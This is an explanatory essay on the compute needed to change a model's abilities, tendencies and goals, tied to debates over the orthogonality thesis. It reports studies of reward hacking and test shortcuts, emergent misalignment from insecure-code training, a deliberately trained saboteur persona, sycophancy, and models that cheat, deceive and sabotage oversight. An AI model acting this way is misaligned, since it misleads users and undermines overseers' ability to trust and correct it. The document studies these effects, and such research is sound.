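Fine-tuning can also remove abilities, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. The compute ratio doesn't measure this loss, but a developer who wants to keep the old abilities has to use more compute to train on old material. OpenAI did this when it mixed pretraining text into InstructGPT's reinforcement learning.

In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal trained models on new tasks by supervised fine-tuning and by reinforcement learning until both did about equally well, then tested the models' earlier abilities. Reinforcement learning preserved far more of them. Forgetting depended mainly on how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from those of the base model, as measured by KL divergence, a standard way to quantify the difference between two probability distributions.

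Reinforcement learning changes the model less than supervised fine-tuning does because it learns from the model's own attempts. It tends to settle on a way of doing the task that the model was already fairly likely to use. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to match the dataset's answers, however much they differ from its own. Forgetting may therefore be worst when the model lacks the ability a task needs, since it has no suitable answers of its own and must change more.

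Reinforcement learning still causes some forgetting within the subject it trains. The decline in pass@256 that Yue and colleagues measured is one example, as rare but correct solutions disappear. Cai and colleagues' method solved 226 formerly unsolved cases, but the number of unsolved cases fell by only 188, from 538 to 350, so the models lost 38 that they could solve before. The usual protection is a penalty for drifting from the starting model, as in the Minecraft experiment, but it doesn't always help. When Yue and colleagues added a small penalty of this kind, pass@1 hardly changed and pass@128 was well below that of the run without it.

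### Tasks without a reliable check

For some goals, the model may have the necessary ability and the developer may have enough compute, but nobody can reliably tell whether an attempt succeeded. For example, the results of strategic advice may take years to appear and depend on many other factors. Generating more rollouts doesn't help if the developer can't tell which ones are good.

A faulty checker does the most harm when the model rarely succeeds. Suppose a checker accepts every correct attempt and 2% of the wrong ones. If the model is right half the time, about 2% of the rewarded attempts are wrong, which is tolerable. If the model is right 1% of the time, two-thirds of the rewarded attempts are wrong, and training mostly reinforces failures. Training a skill the base model lacks therefore requires a more accurate checker than training one it already has.

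*Checking the Checkers* finds that the damage from a checker's errors depends partly on their structure, since a model can exploit a consistent flaw. It also depends on whether the model ever produces the behaviour that triggers the flaw. A weak model may never find it, and in one study a Llama model resisted exploiting a flawed reward even after researchers had primed it to do so, while Qwen models of similar size exploited it. The other factors are the length of training, the penalties that restrain the model, and the supply of rewards it can earn without exploiting the flaw. A checker that was adequate for one model can therefore fail for a more capable one, or for the same model after more training.

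When answers can't be checked directly, training can reward the model's most common answer instead. This worked almost as well as using correct answers for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but it can't correct a mistake that the model makes in most of its attempts. Human preferences and model judges with written criteria extend reinforcement learning to essays and research reports, but training then rewards whatever persuades the judge. Most of the effort of adapting a model to these tasks therefore goes into defining and measuring success.

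## What it costs to change what a model aims at

Most of the compute figures so far are for improving how well a model does a task. A developer can also train a model to use its existing skills for a different purpose, such as inserting security flaws into a program instead of pointing them out. This should take very little compute if the cheap-goals rule holds, because the skills stay the same.

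### Abilities, tendencies and ends

"A new objective" can mean a new ability, a new tendency or a new end. An ability is something a model can do under favourable conditions, such as finding a security flaw when a prompt asks for it. A tendency is what the model usually does when it could respond in several ways, such as whether it mentions the flaw unprompted. An end is an outcome that a system works towards across situations, changing its methods as needed. A model whose end is to keep a program secure would check for flaws even when asked to add an unrelated feature, and would find another way to test the code if its usual tools stopped working.

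Benchmarks and pass@k measure abilities, and counting how often a response occurs across many prompts measures tendencies. Testing whether a model aims at an outcome is harder, because a researcher has to change the situation so that the model's usual behaviour no longer produces that outcome, then see whether the model finds another way to produce it. Almost all the experiments below count responses to short prompts, so they measure tendencies.

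Cursor's coding model, Composer 2.5, found different shortcuts to passing its tests. This comes closer to showing that a model has a goal, although it happened only within the kind of task the model was training on. The same training also improved its coding, so we can't separate out the compute used to instill any goal.

### A reward with the wrong sign

An early experiment accidentally gave a model a completely different aim. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2 to continue book excerpts in a "positive and happy" way. People chose the best of four continuations, and the researchers used these choices for RLHF, with the usual penalty for drifting from the original model.

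People preferred the continuations of a model trained with 5,000 comparisons to the original model's 88% of the time, and using 20,000 comparisons did not improve the result. Each comparison was a choice among four options, which carries at most 2 bits, so the 5,000 comparisons held at most 10,000 bits, a little over a kilobyte. The useful amount was smaller because two labellers made the same choice only 38% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The reinforcement learning used 2 million continuations.

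In one run, a bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty. Reversing the reward alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but with both reversed, the model optimised for low scores while staying close to natural language. Labellers had been told to score sexually explicit text very low, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else, however innocent the excerpt. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished.

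Once the reward model exists, choosing whether to train toward its highest or lowest scores takes one bit of information. The run with the reversed sign presumably used as much compute as a correct one, and both relied on the fluency that GPT-2 had gained in pretraining. But reversing the sign would not have given a developer sad stories instead of happy ones, because training found whatever the reward model scored lowest.

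Ziegler and colleagues describe the accidental reward reversal in one paragraph and give no measurements. The reversal changed a tendency in GPT-2's writing, but the model wrote only 24 tokens at a time, too few to test whether it was pursuing a goal. GPT-2 also had not been trained as an assistant, so the reversed reward had little established behaviour to overcome. The accident therefore can't show how readily a more capable system, already trained to behave in one way, would adopt the opposite objective.

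### 6,000 examples of insecure code

Betley and colleagues did start from trained assistants. In a 2025 paper, a later version of which appeared in *Nature*, they fine-tuned models on about 6,000 ordinary coding requests answered with insecure code, such as code that lets an attacker run commands on a database. None of the examples mentioned the flaws or stated a harmful intent. The models then answered eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, and some answers were misogynistic or expressed a wish to destroy humanity. This spread of bad behaviour from a narrow dataset is called emergent misalignment.

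According to Drake and Eberstadt (2026) in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Betley and colleagues reported rates of roughly 20% of coherent responses for GPT-4o, about 50% for GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

The control datasets show that training on code in general did not cause the spread. Fine-tuning on 6,000 secure answers did not cause it, and *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that insecure code presented as educational did not cause it either. A model trained on the educational version still learns to write insecure code, but the examples give an innocent reason for it.

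If the examples averaged 500 tokens, one pass through them would cover 3 million tokens, or about 0.00002% of the 18 trillion used to pretrain Qwen2.5. That is a smaller share than even LIMA's fine-tuning took.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions in each. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on incorrect answers in any of the fields, but not after training on correct ones. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car-maintenance advice included robbing a bank among its suggestions. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice.

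The effect also appeared under reinforcement learning. When Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, for inaccurate answers, it became misaligned on unrelated questions. A score carries much less information than a written example, so they suggest that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

### Explanations for the spread

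Wang and colleagues attribute the spread to the characters a model learns to imitate in pretraining. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into separate features, and found one that was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Increasing this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and reducing it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. On this account, training can easily make insecure code more likely by strengthening a malicious or careless character, which also makes the character's other behaviour more likely.

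*Re-Emergent Misalignment* suggests a different explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training. But Wang and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on bad advice misaligned a version of GPT-4o without safety training about as much as the safety-trained version. Erosion may contribute to misalignment in ordinary assistants, but it can't be the whole cause.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that the model does not switch to an evil character. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representation. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts closer to the data led to more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. When they instead told a model to act as an evil character, distance made no difference.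 Rewriting the training material in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, roughly halved the effect on average.

The correlation probably overstates how well distance predicts any single answer, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the network layer with the best result, although many other layers showed the same pattern. Their results still make a complete change of character unlikely. A character feature could have more influence on prompts that resemble the training data, which would fit both sets of findings.

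The training method also affects how far misalignment spreads. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the insecure code and got misaligned answers to 3.4% of unrelated questions with LoRA, but only 0.3% when they updated every parameter. LoRA ran on a single small GPU, while full fine-tuning needed eight H100s. They suggest that a broad change of character is easier to learn when training can make only limited changes to the network, while full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the narrow habit instead. With bad medical advice, however, full fine-tuning led to misalignment in more than 20% of answers. Some of these results come from single runs, and all are for one family of models.

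### Cheap to move and hard to move alone

The most direct reading of emergent misalignment supports the rule that changing a model's goals takes little compute. Training on a few thousand examples changed how a very capable assistant answered questions about people, power and money, and the compute was negligible compared with pretraining.

However, nobody had chosen that change. The dataset trained the model to write insecure code, but the model's answers changed on many other subjects as well. According to Li and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue that broad misalignment is easier to produce than misalignment limited to one task. If so, a developer who wanted a model to behave badly in exactly one way would need extra data or compute to keep its other behavior unchanged, and the amount needed to set a goal would depend on how precisely the developer wanted to set it.

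An experiment by Drake and Eberstadt shows how hard it can be to change what a model aims at. They identified a direction in Qwen2.5's internal activity associated with misaligned answers and steered the model away from it during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. This raised the share of misaligned answers from about 24% to 50%, while steering in random directions did not raise it. A simpler method worked for insecure code. Adding context to the training prompts that accounted for the bad code reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 4.75% to zero, much as the educational framing had done. So developers can't replace these models' aims like a separate part, but a few words of context can sometimes contain the change.

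Both readings concern tendencies. Even GPT-4.1 gave acceptable answers about half the time, which would be unexpected of a system that consistently pursued a harmful end. Different bad datasets also led to different patterns of misbehaviour. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found no strong sign of misalignment in its models on a standard test of responses to harmful requests. Their bad answers came mainly in response to harmless questions. Wang and colleagues came somewhat closer to testing whether a model pursues an end when they trained models to cheat on coding problems. These models became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, although they scored zero on the main misalignment test.

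### How long a change lasts

A tendency that takes little training to create may also take little to remove. Wang and colleagues trained the misaligned GPT-4o further on secure code, and after 120 examples its misalignment score had fallen to 0.1%. The same amount of training on correct health advice reduced the score to 0.5%, but that model still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

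Rao and colleagues saw a similarly fast recovery in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, where about 40 examples of safe financial advice undid much of the effect of training on risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and a model that had recovered became misaligned again when they trained it on risky advice again. The GPT-4o result used other data, so this doesn't overturn it, but 120 examples is an unreliable general estimate of how much data recovery takes.

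Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue more generally in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that fine-tuned models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. In one experiment, they fine-tuned language models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models trained on more positive reviews began with higher sentiment scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower than those of models trained on fewer. After the initial drop, further negative examples had much less effect.

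A high score leaves more room to fall, which could explain the faster drop but not why the models with more positive training finished lower. The drop was faster in larger Qwen models, across sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and in TinyLlama versions with more pretraining, across a range of 2 to 3 trillion tokens.

Ji and colleagues explain the pattern by treating a model as a compressed record of all its training data. When a small new dataset disturbs the model, the disturbance is shared out according to

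|D₁| × Δ₁ ≈ |D₂| × Δ₂,

where |D| is the size of each earlier dataset and Δ how far the model's output moves away from it. They compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, of which the weaker stretches further. In the earlier example, with 5 trillion tokens of pretraining and 2 billion of supervised fine-tuning, the same disturbance would move the model 2,500 times as far from its fine-tuning data as from its pretraining data. On this view, a low adaptation ratio means that a behaviour is easy to displace as well as cheap to install.

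The factor of 2,500 is too simple to take literally. Its derivation assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, which Ji and colleagues list as a limitation, and ignores the order in which a model sees its datasets. The reversion experiments measured only sentiment and safety scores, so they show how tendencies revert but not whether a model's goal would also revert.

### Text about AI in the pretraining data

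If models drift back towards pretraining, text about AI systems in the pretraining data could shape how the models behave later. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, changing only the text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web data and another on data with most discussion of AI filtered out. For two more, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly (for one model) or well (for the other) in high-stakes situations.

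The test had 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI system designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI system's own goals. The researchers wrote the synthetic documents around 2,671 of the scenarios and held out the other 1,503.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, scenarios matched by documents | Misaligned choices, separate scenarios |
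| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web data | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 40% to 6% is the stronger result, because the model had seen no documents about those scenarios. Good examples also had a much larger effect than bad examples, which made no difference on the separate scenarios.

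Some of the benefit survived post-training. After the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose pretraining data included good examples made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary data. A model's aims, at least in the sense of tendencies, therefore come partly from pretraining, which uses most of the compute.

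They don't seem to need much of that compute, however. In another version, Tice and colleagues continued pretraining the finished base model for only 1 billion tokens, half of them synthetic. After post-training, it made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, against 13.2% for the model trained on good examples throughout. The extra billion tokens are about 0.2% of the base training. Each full run took around 20,000 H100-hours, so this step would have taken roughly 36. If a 32-billion-parameter model generated the synthetic half, that would have used nearly as much compute again.

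The amount of data alone does not easily explain this result. The late version contained about one-eleventh as much synthetic text and did almost as well, so timing matters too. Relevance may matter as much. Post-training used about 4 billion tokens in its supervised stage alone, but its safety examples dealt mainly with misuse by people rather than with AI systems seeking power or deceiving their developers. It may have left the earlier tendencies in place because so few of its examples addressed them.

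Tice and colleagues tested models by having them choose between two written options, which they say measures the models' propensities rather than whether they would act on them. They also say that researchers still know little about how language models form goals. Each model came from a single training run. Average scores on ability tests fell by two to four points, and the added text didn't protect the models from emergent misalignment.

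### Training a character on purpose

Companies also shape an assistant's personality deliberately. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) published a complete recipe for doing this and used it to train three open models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, to adopt each of 11 characters, including a sarcastic assistant, a loving one and a saboteur that hides malice in apparently helpful advice.

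For each character, the researchers wrote a first-person "constitution" of about ten sentences. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered prompts while following the constitution, and the model in training answered the same prompts without it. DPO then made the larger model's answers more likely. The trained model then wrote 10,000 reflections on its character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and supervised fine-tuning on these 12,000 transcripts strengthened the character further. Both training stages used LoRA.

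The same procedure produced the loving assistant and the saboteur; only the constitution and the data generated from it changed. Ten sentences contain very little information, so nearly everything about how a loving or malicious assistant talks must have come from the two models. As with s1, the compute used to train the larger model isn't counted in the compute used to train the character.

To see what training had changed, Maiya and colleagues told each model to adopt one of two personality traits without naming it, and a second model judged which it had chosen. They did this 25,000 times with a list of about 150 traits. The three models' rankings of the traits had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the same characters. The trained characters also held up better against prompts designed to break them than characters created by instructions alone, and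 training did not lower the models' scores on common tests of ability.

Other tendencies seem to need even fewer examples. For an experiment, *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used about 20 examples to make models of 7 to 20 billion parameters sycophantic (too ready to flatter or agree with users) and about 1,000 to make them exploit flawed rewards. These are the amounts used, not measured minimums.

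Character training mostly changes an assistant's manner. When asked where to buy steroids, the caring, sarcastic and poetic versions all declined to help, each in its own style. The saboteur is a bigger change because its advice is meant to harm the user. But the trait test measures which personality a model adopts in a reply, not whether it would pursue a harmful plan through a long task or change its approach when the first attempt failed.

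## Whether cheap adaptation shows that goals and intelligence vary independently

The same training method can produce both a loving assistant and a saboteur. This seems to support what philosophers argued well before such assistants existed, that a system of any intelligence could have almost any goal.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the claim that intelligence and final goals vary independently. He pictured them as two axes of a graph on which nearly every point is a possible agent. He used "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and "final goal" to mean a goal that the agent pursues for its own sake. Under the thesis, a superintelligent system's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on Boracay.

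Bostrom allowed a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent system with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He also noted that the thesis is about what is logically possible, so it doesn't imply that giving a superintelligent system a chosen goal would be easy, even for someone who knew how to build the intelligence.

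Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defended the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal isn't unmanageably complex and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. This is trivially true for an agent that maximises a utility function (a separate formula for scoring outcomes), because a designer can replace the formula and leave everything else alone. Neural networks are a harder case because they need not contain such a formula.

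In one of his arguments that goals and intelligence vary independently, Armstrong imagines a system that accurately predicts the consequences of any decision. A less capable system with goal G could query it about each option and choose the one that serves G best. Together, the two would form a highly intelligent agent with goal G. Anyone who rejects the thesis has to explain why nobody could build such a predictor, or why it would fail for some goals. Armstrong thought it very unlikely that all superintelligent systems would share the same few goals. He found it more plausible that no system people could build would have certain kinds of goal.

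He also used AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises whatever reward it receives but can't run on any real computer. *Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis* claims to refute the thesis by showing that intelligence depends on embodiment, because AIXI can perform arbitrarily well or badly depending on the abstract machine that runs it. Even if this is right, the argument from the predictor doesn't need AIXI.

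Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference page that presents Eliezer Yudkowsky's version, separates a weak form from a strong one. In the weak form, for any computationally tractable goal, there is some possible agent that pursues it. In the strong form, this agent needn't be inefficient or oddly built, because pursuing the goal adds no difficulty beyond working out how to achieve it. In the page's example, aliens offer to pay a million dollars for every paperclip, and people would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same questions, so it should do at least as well. If some goals were unusually hard to keep, or to pass on to a successor, that would count against the thesis.

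In the comments on Arbital's page about the orthogonality thesis, Paul Christiano objected to how confident its supporters were. Yudkowsky proposed counting the thesis as true if a paperclip maximiser could be 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources. Christiano wanted the thesis to require that this efficiency approach 100% as systems became more sophisticated, and he doubted that it would. For example, some useful algorithms might naturally optimise an agent's own sensory inputs, and redirecting those algorithms towards the outside world might always take a fixed fraction of the agent's resources. Compute requirements are more relevant to this dispute than to Bostrom's original claim.

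### Goals bound up with the means of pursuing them

In *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), Jessica Taylor rejects both the strong form and its opposite, which she calls diagonality, the idea that final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases. In her view, agents don't divide neatly into fixed values and improving beliefs. An agent's values also tend to change as it becomes more intelligent, but not all agents end up with the same values.

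Taylor starts from the limits on computation. An ideally rational agent could have any utility function, but finding its best action in a complex environment is intractable, so real agents have to approximate. They also have to express their goals in the concepts they have, and they replace those concepts as they become more intelligent. Human values, for example, developed before anyone knew modern physics, and it's unclear how they should apply to the world physics describes. Taylor expects paperclips to seem a natural thing to care about at around human-level intelligence, but less natural above that level.

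She also argues that behaviour alone doesn't reveal what an agent wants. Suppose an agent chooses the action a that maximises

Σ P(w) × U(a, w),

where P(w) is the probability it gives to a possible world w and U(a, w) is the value it places on the result of acting there. A second agent gives every rainy world twice the weight and values every outcome in those worlds half as much. Each product is the same apart from a constant, so the two agents always choose the same action despite having different beliefs and values. Similarly, a model that writes insecure code might be acting as a malicious programmer or might have inferred that the user wants an example of bad code. The educational framing that prevented emergent misalignment changed this interpretation without changing the code.

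*Orthogonality is expensive* (2023) describes how training can tie competence to a particular goal. In a fully modular agent, a world model predicts consequences, a reward function ranks them, and a planner searches for the best option. Replacing the reward function gives the agent a new goal. But planning at every step takes a lot of compute, so developers often train a network to choose good actions directly. The network relies on heuristics that worked for one reward and may work badly for another. It also may not have learned facts that didn't affect its original reward. For example, a chess network trained only to win might be little help to someone who wanted to keep as many pawns as possible.

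*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation*, by the same author, classifies GPT models as systems that learn their responses in training rather than plan at run time. Current reasoning models do some search while they answer, so they fall between the two.

Readers of *Orthogonality is expensive* objected that the orthogonality thesis is about which agents a designer could construct, while the post is about whether a finished agent can switch goals as it runs. The author accepted the distinction. Fine-tuning doesn't fit either description exactly, because it gives an existing network a new goal by changing the network. The small amount of compute it needs therefore shows that a little retraining can redirect the network's heuristics, but not that the network keeps its goal in a separate part.

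Taylor's view is also compatible with much of the weak thesis. Wei Dai replied to her that giving AI systems the right values matters as much as ever if superintelligent systems can end up with different values, only some of which match what people care about. But Taylor doubts the weak thesis too, because some goals may not survive a move to more realistic concepts. She guesses that intelligence and values are only 3 degrees apart, where 90 would mean fully independent, but admits it's unclear what that number measures.

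### The argument from cost

Bostrom and Armstrong wrote before developers had adapted large language models, and neither argued from compute. An argument from the adaptation ratios would need four premises:

1. Most training compute goes into learning that would serve any goal.
2. After that learning, each further goal takes little compute.
3. The goals that developers have tried are a fair sample of possible goals.
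4. If a new goal takes little compute, it is separable from the competence that serves it.

Together they would imply that goals and intelligence vary independently, at least in systems trained this way.

#### Does most of the compute serve any goal?

Some recent models don't fit the first two premises. By Cursor's figures, adapting Composer 2.5 to coding took several times as much compute as pretraining its base model.

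The best reply is that this compute went into building skill rather than giving the model a new goal. The objective was to pass the tests throughout reinforcement learning. A fair estimate of the compute needed to instill a goal would compare two goals that require the same skills, such as finding security flaws to fix them and finding them to exploit them. The loving assistant and the saboteur are close to such a pair, and they took about the same amount of training.

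However, this reply weakens the first premise. If a demanding goal needs a lot of skill that is useful for little else, shared pretraining accounts for less of the compute needed than the argument assumes.

#### Are the goals a fair sample?

Developers have mostly trained models to follow instructions, solve mathematics problems, write code, search the web and adopt recognisable characters. People write about all of these at length, and most can be graded automatically or by a judge that needs little compute. Nobody in these studies trained a model to count the grains of sand on Boracay, and a goal with no name in any human language is even less likely to appear in a benchmark. Researchers also tend to choose tasks they expect to be able to train, so estimates based on this sample are probably too low for the compute needed to train goals in general.

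An argument by Taylor about the length of a description shows why this matters. She reads the strong form as

K(agent) ≈ K(intelligence) + K(goal) + constant,

where K is the length of the shortest code for each item. But a goal can reuse concepts that the agent already has. Suppose that kindness takes a million bits to define from scratch but only 1,000 bits for a model trained on human text. Suppose also that some alien goal takes a million bits either way, because it has nothing in common with the model's concepts. The kind agent then has a much shorter description than the formula predicts. On this reading, a very cheap goal is evidence that the goal and the intelligence are related, which is the opposite of what the argument from cost needs.

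A defender of the strong form can answer that even if familiar goals are easier to install, strange ones carry no extra difficulty. In the example, the alien goal adds only its own length. This answer fits Arbital's wording, which rules out only extra difficulty, but the defender has to give up the idea that every goal would take as little compute to install as the ones developers have tried.

The sample may also be broader than it looks. Armstrong points out that people have far more varied instrumental goals than final ones. They walk dogs, solve equations or press buttons in a set order because someone pays them to. The human text used to train a model describes all kinds of work done for pay, and if Arbital's paperclip argument is right, an agent that wanted the result for its own sake would need the same know-how. One reader of *Orthogonality is expensive* suggested that foundation models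 are good at pursuing any goal a human might plausibly have, which is a very wide range but narrower than Bostrom's.

Some goals may not fit in the model. *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* argues that an agent smaller than its world has to compress it, so some concepts will be too large to represent. A reply to that post counts such goals as intractable, which would exclude them from the thesis.

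When a goal has no reliable check, the difficulty lies with the developer rather than the agent. An agent that already wanted to give good long-term advice might have no unusual trouble pursuing that aim, but a developer may have no reward that would instil it. Arbital reports that Christiano gave significant probability to a related possibility, that developers can adequately supervise only goals defined directly on an agent's sensory data, so powerful systems could not stably hold human-friendly goals. If so, current experiments, which use goals that are easy to check, leave out the most important exceptions to the claim that goals and intelligence vary independently.

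#### Does a low cost mean that the goal is separate?

Training on insecure code took almost no compute, but it also changed what models wrote about people and money. If a model's aims were a separate part, a developer could change one without affecting the model's behaviour elsewhere. A little compute can therefore be enough to change a thoroughly entangled system. Changing a modular system can also take a lot of compute, if successes are so rare that training takes a long time to find them.

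Bostrom's orthogonality thesis concerns the relationship between goals and intelligence, so it allows goals to be linked to one another. The models with emergent misalignment still wrote coherent answers. Several bad tendencies may change together and still be independent of ability. Adaptation can reduce ability, as InstructGPT's alignment tax showed, but it doesn't have to. These side effects are strong evidence against a replaceable goal module but only weak evidence against the thesis.

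The compute figures may matter more for how a goal affects the way an agent works than for which goals it could have. *Emergent morality in AI weakens the Orthogonality Thesis* discusses David Hume's argument that facts alone can't establish what anyone ought to do. The post treats this argument as strong support for the claim that an intelligent system could have any final goal, but as weak when applied to how the system pursues that goal.

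Pretraining also has its own objective, so the base model picks up tendencies along with its abilities. Experiments by Tice and colleagues suggest that some of these tendencies survive post-training.

A defender can reply that text prediction was the training objective but isn't necessarily the model's final goal. Developers have also put abilities learned through prediction to many other uses, so competence doesn't have to stay tied to the objective that produced it. But this may be true mainly because the text was so varied. Training a network from the start on one narrow reward would not push it to learn what other goals require. Heavy reinforcement learning could also make a broadly pretrained model less flexible. The reader who thought foundation models could pursue any plausible human goal expected this to hold best without reinforcement learning on outcomes, but guessed that some flexibility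 would survive it.

### Possibility, cost and likelihood

Bostrom's thesis doesn't depend on how much compute it takes to give a model a goal. A single working example shows that a combination of goal and intelligence is possible, so an adaptation ratio of 570% supports the thesis as well as one of 0.1%. However, the example shows this only for the intelligence of the model in question. A failed attempt doesn't refute the thesis, since another method might succeed.

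Compute ratios bear more directly on the strong form, which is about added difficulty. But before using a ratio to test it, a researcher would have to subtract the compute spent on learning missing skills and allow for the difficulty of the goal itself. None of the published ratios includes these adjustments.

Even if training can produce a particular goal, it may not be likely to. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people often infer "likely" from "possible", partly because the word "orthogonal" suggests that two things are uncorrelated. In its author's informal poll, 14 of 16 respondents took the orthogonality thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have little or no relationship. In a reworded version, 10 of 13 chose descriptions of theoretical possibility, so the wording probably influenced the answers.

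The post gives several reasons why intelligence and goals might be related in practice. For instance, nearly all developers want systems that are compatible with people, and learning to model social behaviour may require some real social motivation. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) adds that among agents that compete and improve themselves, goals that favour greater intelligence and keeping options open have an advantage. The amount of compute needed for another fine-tuning run is little evidence for or against these reasons.

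The compute needed to give a system a goal still affects how likely systems are to have that goal, in two ways. If changing an aim takes little compute, many more people can do it, and mistakes such as the reversed reward in OpenAI's GPT-2 experiment can install an aim nobody wanted. Differences in compute requirements could also decide which systems win a competition. In the comments on Arbital's page, Christiano imagined two projects whose productivity varies randomly, typically by a factor of two, with the more productive one taking over the world. A project with a 5% disadvantage would still win about 48% of the time. By the same calculation, a project with half the productivity would win about 24% of the time, and one with a tenth about 1%. Goals that make a project slightly less productive would therefore prevail almost as often as others, while a tenfold disadvantage could nearly eliminate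 them.

### An experiment on distant goals

Researchers could test the strong form by adapting copies of one base model to goals increasingly far from its training data and comparing the compute each copy needs to reach the same performance. Using a model with published training data, such as Olmo 3, would make it easier to check how far each goal is from that data.

The goals should all use the same skills. The researchers could build a simulated factory that a model runs by text commands, and first train the model on neutral exercises until it knows what each command does. One copy would then learn to fill customers' orders, another to make as many paperclips as possible, and a third to leave a prime number of items on every shelf. A fourth would learn to maximise a score that a short, randomly generated program computes from the factory's final state.

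A conventional search program with access to the simulator could find good solutions for each goal, which would help in three ways:

- **Performance:** each copy would train until it reached, say, 80% of the search program's best score.
- **Difficulty:** the researchers would keep only goals that took the search program about the same effort, since the strong form allows harder goals to cost more.
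- **Distance:** they would measure how improbable the base model finds the successful command sequences. A goal whose solutions look stranger to the model is further from what it has learned.

The researchers would also have to match how often random commands earn a reward across goals, because rare rewards can make any goal take a lot of compute to learn. The compute total for each goal should include discarded rollouts and the search for training settings, and each run needs several repeats.

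Suppose filling orders takes one unit of compute. If the other three goals took between 0.9 and 1.3 units, the strong form would have passed a real test. If they took 3, 20 and 200 units in order of distance, ordinary goals would take little compute largely because they are familiar. That result would fit the idea that a network's heuristics suit some goals better than others, although it wouldn't show that any of the goals was impossible.

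Another comparison would closely match the paperclip argument. For each goal, researchers would train one copy of a model with the goal stated in its prompt, and another copy on the same reward but without the goal in the prompt. The first copy resembles the people whom the aliens pay, while the second has to acquire the goal through training. The difference in compute would estimate how much compute it takes to give a model a goal that it could already pursue on request.

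The tests should check whether each model still pursues its goal when its habits no longer work, for example by breaking the machine it usually relies on or starting it with unfamiliar stock. The researchers should also retrain each finished copy for one of the other goals. If switching from orders to paperclips took much more compute than training the original copy for paperclips, the first goal would have shaped the model's competence in a way that hindered the second.

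Familiarity could still be a stand-in for something else, such as how simple a goal is. To check, the researchers could pretrain two models on the same data, but remove text about a particular goal from one model's copy, much as Tice and colleagues filtered out discussion of AI. If that model then needed more compute to adapt to that goal, but the same amount for other goals, pretraining on the text must have done part of the training that the goal requires.

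An experiment on one base model can't test Taylor's main claim, that values change as intelligence grows. The researchers would have to repeat the whole experiment with models of several sizes. If the extra compute needed for distant goals shrank steadily as the models became more capable, the strong form would look more plausible for the systems its supporters have in mind. If it grew, or if larger models increasingly reinterpreted the odd goals as something more natural, the results would favour obliqueness.
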